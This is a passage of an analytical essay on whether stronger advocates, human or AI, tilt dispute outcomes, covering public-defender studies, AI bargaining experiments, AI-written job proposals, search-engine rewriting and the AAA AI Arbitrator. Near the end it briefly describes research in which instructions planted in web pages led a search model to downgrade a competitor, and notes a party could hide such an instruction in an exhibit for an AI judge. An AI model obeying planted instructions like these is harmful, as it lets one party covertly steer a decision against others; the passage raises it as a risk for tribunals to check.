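After adjusting for the defendants' characteristics, Anderson and Heaton estimate that public defenders reduced the chance of a life sentence by 16 percentage points, or 62%, and expected time in prison by 24%. Their estimate of a 19% reduction in murder convictions is less certain, because it is not statistically significant without the adjustments or after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Public defenders had no significant effect on whether a defendant was found guilty of at least one charge.

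When Anderson and Heaton ignored the random assignment and compared defendants by the lawyer they ended up with, the reduction in life sentences shrank from 16 points to about five. The way clients and lawyers find each other can therefore hide a real effect or create a false one, and nobody knows which way it biases the New Jersey results.

The Philadelphia public defenders were also better equipped. They were salaried, worked in pairs, and had investigators and some funding for expert witnesses, while appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for funding. More of the defenders' clients also pleaded guilty. So the effect includes better preparation and different bargaining as well as better argument.

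Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* compared co-defendants in San Francisco who had different types of lawyer. Public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of sentences by 10%. Research on individual court-appointed lawyers is newer. Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) estimate how much each one adds, using cases that appear to have been assigned at random, and know of only one other paper that does this.

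### Trials that randomized offers of help

A few civil legal aid providers with more applicants than they could serve have let researchers choose at random whom to offer help. Greiner and Pattanayak's *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* describes one such experiment, which covered 207 unemployment benefit appeals in Massachusetts. Law students at the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, supervised by experienced lawyers, offered to represent some of the claimants.

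Claimants offered representation won 76% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. The difference is not statistically significant, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of six points to a gain of 16. The offer delayed the decision by about two weeks, which hurts claimants waiting for benefits. Greiner and Pattanayak suggest that these claimants may have been unusually capable, that the issues may have been simple, or that the hearings may already have suited people without lawyers. The judges asked many of the questions themselves, so an advocate may have had little to add. The trial also measured the effect of being offered representation, not of having it, and some claimants without an offer found help elsewhere.

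Hiring an advocate can prompt the other side to hire one too. The students sometimes had the claimant request the employer's file, because a letter from the students might remind the employer of the hearing and lead it to bring a lawyer. A trial that randomizes help for one side therefore measures the effect of that help combined with the other side's response, whereas the New Jersey table separates them.

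Two later eviction trials gave different results. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, compared offering tenants in a Massachusetts Housing Court full representation with referring them to a lawyer who helped for the day, and found no statistically significant effect. In the second trial, in a nearby District Court, about two-thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those who received only limited help.

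The trials were small. J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, reports 184 cases in the first (*Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*) and 129 in the second (*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance in a District Court*). The courts differed, and so did the lawyers' approaches. In slides on the two trials, Greiner and colleagues describe the District Court lawyers as seeking out and screening tenants and then litigating aggressively. The Housing Court lawyers took whoever came to them and concentrated on brokering deals. Any of these differences could explain the results.

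Greiner and Pattanayak reviewed dozens of earlier studies that compared civil cases with and without lawyers, and found only two they could trust, both randomized. The New Jersey table is also unreliable by that standard, though they stress that an untrustworthy result may still be correct. None of the experiments discussed here randomized lawyers for both sides, so none tests whether the two sides' manipulation cancels out.

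### What repeat litigants know

In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that equally good lawyers would not put the parties on an equal footing. Insurers, landlords and large firms go to court repeatedly, while most of their opponents go once. These repeat players can use what they learned in one dispute to write the next contract. They know the court's staff and habits, and they can accept losing one case to win ten others. They can also settle cases that might set an unfavorable precedent and fight those that might set a good one. In Galanter's account, better lawyers add to these advantages, but a one-time litigant with an excellent lawyer still lacks the other advantages.

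Kevin McGuire tested part of Galanter's argument in 1995 with cases before the US Supreme Court, and found that lawyers with more experience there won more often. Abrams and Yoon object that in such studies, experienced lawyers may win more often because they get better cases. McGuire's study also doesn't test much of Galanter's argument, which is about the client's experience rather than the lawyer's.

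The Las Vegas data better isolate the lawyer's effect, because the office assigned cases at random. Clients whose lawyers had ten more years in the office received sentences about 17% shorter, while the rank of a lawyer's law school made no significant difference. Abrams and Yoon think familiarity with local police, prosecutors and judges may matter as much as knowledge of the law. Weaker lawyers may also have left the office sooner, which would make experience look more valuable than it is.

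Clients' experience with arbitration may affect whether they hire a lawyer. In New Jersey, employers hired one in 57% of their first arbitrations and 68% from the fifth onward, though the trend is only weakly significant. Unions started at 81% and changed little.

### From lawyers to AI advocates

The cost of a lawyer kept some parties in New Jersey, especially small unions, from hiring one, and it took most of two decades before nearly all parties on both sides had one. An AI draft costs almost nothing, so disputes with an advocate on only one side should become rare much sooner. Less money should be wasted too, since the Pittsburgh plaintiff's loss came from the lawyer's fee. Some advocates will still be stronger than others, and the studies of public defenders are better evidence on the effect of that difference than the New Jersey table.

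Human lawyers are still an imperfect guide to the size of the effect. They interview witnesses, hire experts, bargain and tell clients when to ask for less. An AI that only writes a submission from a fixed file does none of this. But the gap between AI advocates in Suttle and Lillis's experiments was wide even though the advocates only wrote, so an AI's smaller role doesn't guarantee a smaller effect.

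Human arbitrators differ, and in New Jersey each side could veto those it thought biased. If one model decides thousands of disputes, the same bias affects all of them, and a veto is useless unless the tribunal offers another model. The advantage Galanter described for repeat players also grows, because a building firm with many disputes can train its advocate on that model's verdicts. The firm's clients could narrow the gap by pooling their records, much as individual claimants now benefit from a specialist law firm's experience.

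Both parties may also use the same model. This has no close equivalent among human lawyers, because conflict-of-interest rules stop one office from representing opposing sides. In Philadelphia the public defender could not even represent two defendants in the same case. A shared model would remove much of the inequality that random assignment revealed in Las Vegas. But a model that misses a clause in the builder's contract when arguing for one side may well miss it when arguing for the other, whereas a second lawyer with different training might have caught it.

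Human judges often know the lawyers who appear before them. A judge who has caught a lawyer exaggerating can discount that lawyer's next submission, as the judge in the economic models does, so lawyers have a reason to protect their reputations. A language-model judge with no memory of earlier cases can't do this on its own, but a tribunal could keep a record of each advocate's false citations and include it in the case file.

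## Bargaining, hiring, search and arbitration where several sides use AI

In some markets, more than one side already uses AI. AI agents have haggled with each other over secondhand goods, job applicants have used AI to write competing applications, and researchers have tested what happens when rival web pages are all optimized for the same AI search engine. These settings lack some features of a dispute before a judge, but in several of them people had real money or goods at stake.

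### An office market with Claude on both sides

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company, which develops the Claude models, ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. Each employee's AI agent then had $100 to spend and a week to post offers, haggle and close deals on the office messaging system, without consulting the employee. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

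Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and employees carried out the deals from only one. In that version and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. This randomized the models of both buyers and sellers, whereas none of the experiments on human lawyers randomized both sides. The comparison between models therefore comes from deals that nobody carried out, though the employees didn't know which version was real until the end.

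Opus did better than Haiku in both roles. Employees made about two more deals when they had Opus than when they had Haiku. When Opus sold an item in one mixed market and Haiku sold the same item in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Anthropic also estimated the effects of the seller's and buyer's models together, using all 782 deals and comparing sales of the same item. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. The table shows what these estimates imply for each pairing, compared with a deal between two Haiku agents.

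| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku sells | – | $2.45 lower |
| Opus sells | $2.68 higher | $0.23 higher |

The pattern is like the one for lawyers in New Jersey. A better agent on one side moves the price, but the price barely changes when both sides have better agents. The figure of 23 cents is weak evidence of cancellation, though. Anthropic's formula adds the two effects together, so it can't distinguish a strong buyer weakening a strong seller's tactics from the two pushing the price in opposite directions. The figure could also be off by roughly $3 either way, and it is an average over many items, some of which may have become more expensive and others cheaper. The deals that took place were also not determined at random. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have found better opportunities, in which case the estimates overstate its skill at haggling.

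The employees rated Opus's and Haiku's deals as almost equally fair. They gave each deal a score between 1 and 7, where a score at either end meant that one side had come off unfairly. The averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, close to the midpoint of 4. Twenty-eight employees had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model was which, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the sample is too small to show that people were indifferent. The fairness ratings are still a warning for a tribunal, because if parties with weaker advocates don't feel badly treated, few of them will complain, and the tribunal will have to compare win rates to discover that stronger advocates have an advantage.

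Some employees told their agents to bargain aggressively. This had no significant effect on whether their items sold or on what they paid as buyers. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. In this market at least, employees could not make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain harder.

Project Deal had no judge and no correct price. Both agents had to agree to every deal, and either could walk away, so the market was more like negotiating a settlement than arguing a case. The builder and the client might well use agents to negotiate before going to the tribunal. What each would accept depends on what they expect the judge to award, so an advantage for one side at the hearing would carry over into the settlement, in addition to any advantage in the bargaining.

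### Agents of unequal strength in simulated sales

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with each other over real products, from electronics to property. The seller's agent knew the retail price and an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its budget, which the researchers varied. The table compares pairings on 39 negotiations that ended in a deal in every pairing. DeepSeek-R1 is the strong model, and the others are weaker.

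| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail price | Average payment compared with first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% less |

Buyers with weaker agents paid 1% to 2% more, while sellers with weaker agents received 7% to 14% less. The average payment in the first row was about $1.4 million, so the last column mostly reflects the most expensive properties. The discounts better show the effect on an ordinary purchase.

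A weak agent hurt its own side more when selling than when buying. The discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Something similar could happen in a dispute if the builder has to prove the claim and the client only has to cast doubt on it. A weak advocate might then hurt builders far more than clients, and a win rate averaged over both sides would not show the difference.

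The weaker agents also made mistakes that had little to do with persuasion. Zhu and colleagues told buyers' agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary. Many revealed them as soon as the seller asked, and some then paid more than the retail price because the seller raised its price to match the budget. A client's agent could make the same mistake in mediation by revealing the most the client would pay. GPT-3.5 and a small Qwen model also agreed to purchases that their owners could not afford.

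These models are now old, and the stronger model in each pairing was better at almost everything. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The buyer and seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew the demand for the product.

Among models from the same company, the more capable one got a larger share of the gains. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains and a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Between companies, general ability was a poor guide to a model's share. Alibaba's best Qwen model is highly capable, but it kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the other companies' best models. Google's best Gemini model kept 48% as a seller and got 67% as a buyer. Swapping which company's model sold and which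 bought changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points, about as much as swapping a strong and a weak model from one company.

It may therefore be hard to tell in advance which party has the stronger advocate. A client who pays for the model with the best general test scores could still be at a disadvantage against an opponent whose cheaper model suits the role better.

Identical agents did not always divide the gains equally either. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A fair bargain need not split the gains in half, but the split should not depend on which company made the agents. A tribunal that gave both parties the same model, so that neither had a better advocate, could still favor builders or clients through its choice of model. It would have to test for this with its own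 judge, because Liang and Xu's bargaining did not involve a judge.

Instructions mattered more here than in Project Deal. Liang and Xu told each agent how much both sides would lose from delay, and these figures explained 90% of the variation in shares produced by the experimental settings. A stated loss from delay changes which offers it makes sense for an agent to accept, whereas an order to be aggressive may change only its manner. A party can exploit this by telling its agent to act as if the party were more patient than it is.

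Even though they could refuse a deal, the least capable models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the most capable. A party before a judge cannot refuse the verdict, but the judge is neutral and could notice an absurd outcome.

### Job applications after writing became cheap

An employer choosing among written applications is more like a judge, because it reads competing texts from people who want to be chosen. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Applicants named a price and wrote a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one responded to the particular job.

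Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same difference in score helped only as much as a $15 cut.

Employers had good reason to pay less attention. In the earlier period, a hired worker whose proposal scored three points higher was about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, the score had no detectable connection with how the job turned out.

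Galdin and Silbert attribute the change to writing no longer taking the effort it once did. Before ChatGPT, applicants spent an average of about a minute and a half reading the job description and replying. Those who spent longer wrote more specific proposals and were more likely to do the job well. In April 2023 the website introduced an AI tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that applicants spent longer on scored lower.

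The proposals' scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer helped employers identify the applicants who would make an effort. This is broadly what the muddled-information model predicts for a reader who knows about the manipulation. Employers did not overvalue polished writing.

To estimate how much worse hiring could become, Galdin and Silbert built a statistical model of the pre-ChatGPT market and removed all the information in the written proposals. In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The actual change after ChatGPT was probably smaller, because employers in 2024 still gave some weight to the proposals.

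The simulated loss is large because the employers had little other evidence of ability. The correlation between proposal scores and estimated ability was 0.55, so the scores accounted for about 30% of the differences in ability. Reputation and the other characteristics an employer could see accounted for about 3%. The judge in the builder's dispute also has the contract, the emails and the photographs, which remain as informative as before even when the submissions become less so. The damage should therefore be smaller in a dispute about documents than in one that depends on the parties' own accounts. A client's long, detailed account of a leaking skylight used to suggest that the leak was serious, but an AI can now write one from a single sentence.

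Average wages in the simulation fell by 5%, which roughly offset employers' loss from hiring less able workers. A builder who loses a case he should have won gets no such compensation.

Other research on hiring has similar results. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, used contracts from Upwork, another freelancing website. After ChatGPT's release, in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, the information in workers' profiles predicted whom clients wanted less accurately, while price predicted it more accurately. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters give little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.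 A tribunal could require parties to disclose their use of AI, but the disclosures would be uninformative once every party used it.

The economist Bo Cowgill is less pessimistic. In Empiricrafting's podcast interview *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, he argues that AI can blur or sharpen the difference between strong and weak candidates, depending on the conditions. It could sharpen the difference if strong candidates benefit more from using it. Disputes may sometimes work the same way, because a sound case usually has more evidence for an AI to find. For example, the judges in Khan and colleagues' study became more accurate as both advocates became more persuasive.

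### Web pages rewritten for an AI reader

AI search engines pass web pages to a language model, which writes an answer that cites some of them. Website owners want the model to cite their page first. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewriting a page helps, and what happens when competitors rewrite theirs too. It used about 1,900 searches and 16,000 documents, including product descriptions, news and arguments on controversial questions.

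An AI rewrote the pages in various ways, such as adopting a more authoritative tone, adding statistics or quotations, and simplifying the language. With GPT-4o-mini as the search model and a single page rewritten, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject brought a statistically significant improvement. Adding a summary at the top of a product description worked best, moving it up by an average of 0.36 places. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the search model, no method helped. Some rewriting made a page's position worse. For example, adding statistics moved pages on controversial questions down by 0.8 places.

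Puerto and colleagues then increased the number of pages using the two most successful methods from one in ten to all ten. The average gain per page using the method fell steadily and approached zero when all ten pages used it.

This apparent cancellation is largely a matter of arithmetic. If two pages compete for two places, one can rise only if the other falls, so their average change is always zero. Similarly, the builder's and the client's chances of winning add up to 100% whether or not their advocates have changed the verdict. To show that the efforts cancel out in each case, the researchers would have had to check whether the pages returned to their original order when all of them used the method.

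Some of their figures suggest that averages can hide a good deal of movement. When one product description had the added summary, its position stayed the same in 61% of searches, improved in 26% and worsened in 13%. The researchers used the search model's default settings, which normally involve some randomness, so some of this movement may have happened even without the summary.

The order in which the model received the pages mattered far more than how they were written. Putting a product description first moved it up by an average of 2.77 places, nearly eight times the gain from the best rewriting method. Website owners can pay specialists to raise their pages in ordinary search results, which also makes the model read them earlier. In a dispute, the tribunal decides which submission comes first and can randomize the order, so neither party can buy this advantage.

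The small effects of rewriting are not very reassuring about AI advocates. The rewriting model applied general advice and never tested its drafts on the search model, so it could not discard changes that backfired. The builder's advocate does test its drafts and discard such changes. Puerto and colleagues also left out dishonest methods. They describe earlier work by Nestaas and colleagues, who planted instructions in web pages for the search model to downgrade a competitor, and found that such attacks led to a prisoner's dilemma. A party could hide a similar instruction in an exhibit, and a tribunal would need to check for it before the judge read the file.

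A search model compares rival texts, as a judge does, but it doesn't have to decide which is right. The pages also don't answer each other, so they resemble the single submissions in the builder's case.

### An AI draft and a human arbitrator

The builder and the client could already take a dispute like theirs to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*. It accepts only low-value cases with no live witnesses or complex issues, according to *International Arbitration*, a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump. Both parties must agree to use the AI; otherwise, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.

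This consent rule gives some protection against tilt, because a client who suspects that the builder has a better AI advocate can insist on a human arbitrator from the start. But the client has to recognize the disadvantage, and the employees in Project Deal mostly did not.

Each party first submits its claims, arguments and evidence, and the law it relies on. The AI summarizes this material, and the party checks the summary and can correct it. The AI then prepares a timeline and an overview of the case, including the main issues, and both parties can comment on them. The parties see nothing more until the award is issued. The AI writes an analysis of the main issues, which a human arbitrator reviews, and then drafts an award for the arbitrator to revise and issue.

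The comments on the overview give each side a limited chance to correct the other's claims, which the builder's imagined tribunal did not offer. But an advocate can also use them to try to get its own wording into the overview, which may shape how both the AI and the arbitrator read everything else. Keeping the draft award private prevents the losing party from arguing with the AI about a decision the AI has already made. Some of Suttle and Lillis's judges gave way easily in that situation. But it also prevents either party from pointing out a factual mistake in the draft.

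How much human review protects the parties depends on how independently the arbitrator decides. The American Arbitration Association states that the AI makes no case decisions and that a person always decides the outcome. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), however, both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which the human arbitrator then reviews, validates and finalizes. The 2026 rules keep this consent. If an advocate has exploited a weakness in the AI, the arbitrator starts from a draft that already favors that advocate's side. A careful arbitrator may notice that an expert never visited the site, but is less likely to notice that the AI's preference for the second submission decided a close case.

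Courts may also ask how much of the work a human arbitrator did. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision in a separate matter set aside an award for overreliance on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect this when an award has no obvious errors, such as invented cases.

The American Arbitration Association reports early results of 20% to 25% faster resolution and cost savings of at least 35%, but doesn't say how many cases these figures cover. Its AI arbitrator had not issued a first award by March 2026, four months after launch, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) found that many lawyers liked the idea but were reluctant to be the first to use it. The association's published results cover time and cost but don't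 compare outcomes by the quality of each side's advocacy, so they provide no evidence yet on whether skilled submissions change the awards or offset each other.

Such evidence would be easier to collect from a larger number of similar cases. According to another law firm, Aceris Law, the association planned to extend the system in 2026 to insurance disputes and to disputes between health insurers and the hospitals or doctors they pay. These involve many small claims with a lot of paperwork. The same insurer would appear in many cases, so the association could compare that insurer's results against stronger and weaker advocates.

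### A preview of the decision

The association also offers parties something close to the stand-in judge that the builder's advocate uses to test its drafts. In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced that its Resolution Simulator applies the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. One party uploads the materials for both sides, reviews the issues the AI identifies, and receives a simulated decision with reasons and references to the file. No human arbitrator takes part. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator*, the association trained the tool on its own past cases and awards.

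The association presents the simulator as a way to find a case's strengths and weaknesses and decide whether to settle. This could improve outcomes on both sides. A builder who learns that his claim is weak may drop it, and one who learns that his submission never mentions the larger skylight can add the email.

The law firm Dechert advises parties to write submissions for an AI reader, with clear headings, exhibits in a logical order and concise statements of their position, and suggests using the simulator for a trial run. None of this advice is manipulative, and a human arbitrator would welcome most of it. But a party could also run many drafts through the simulator to find wording that improves the simulated outcome without strengthening the case. The association could limit this by capping the number of runs per dispute, or by withholding the simulated outcome and showing only the issues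 and the gaps in the evidence.

Even if both parties use the simulator, a building firm with dozens of disputes keeps a repeat player's advantage. Either party has to supply the other side's case when it runs a simulation, so the firm can test its submission against the arguments it expects from the client, but not against whatever the client's AI eventually writes.
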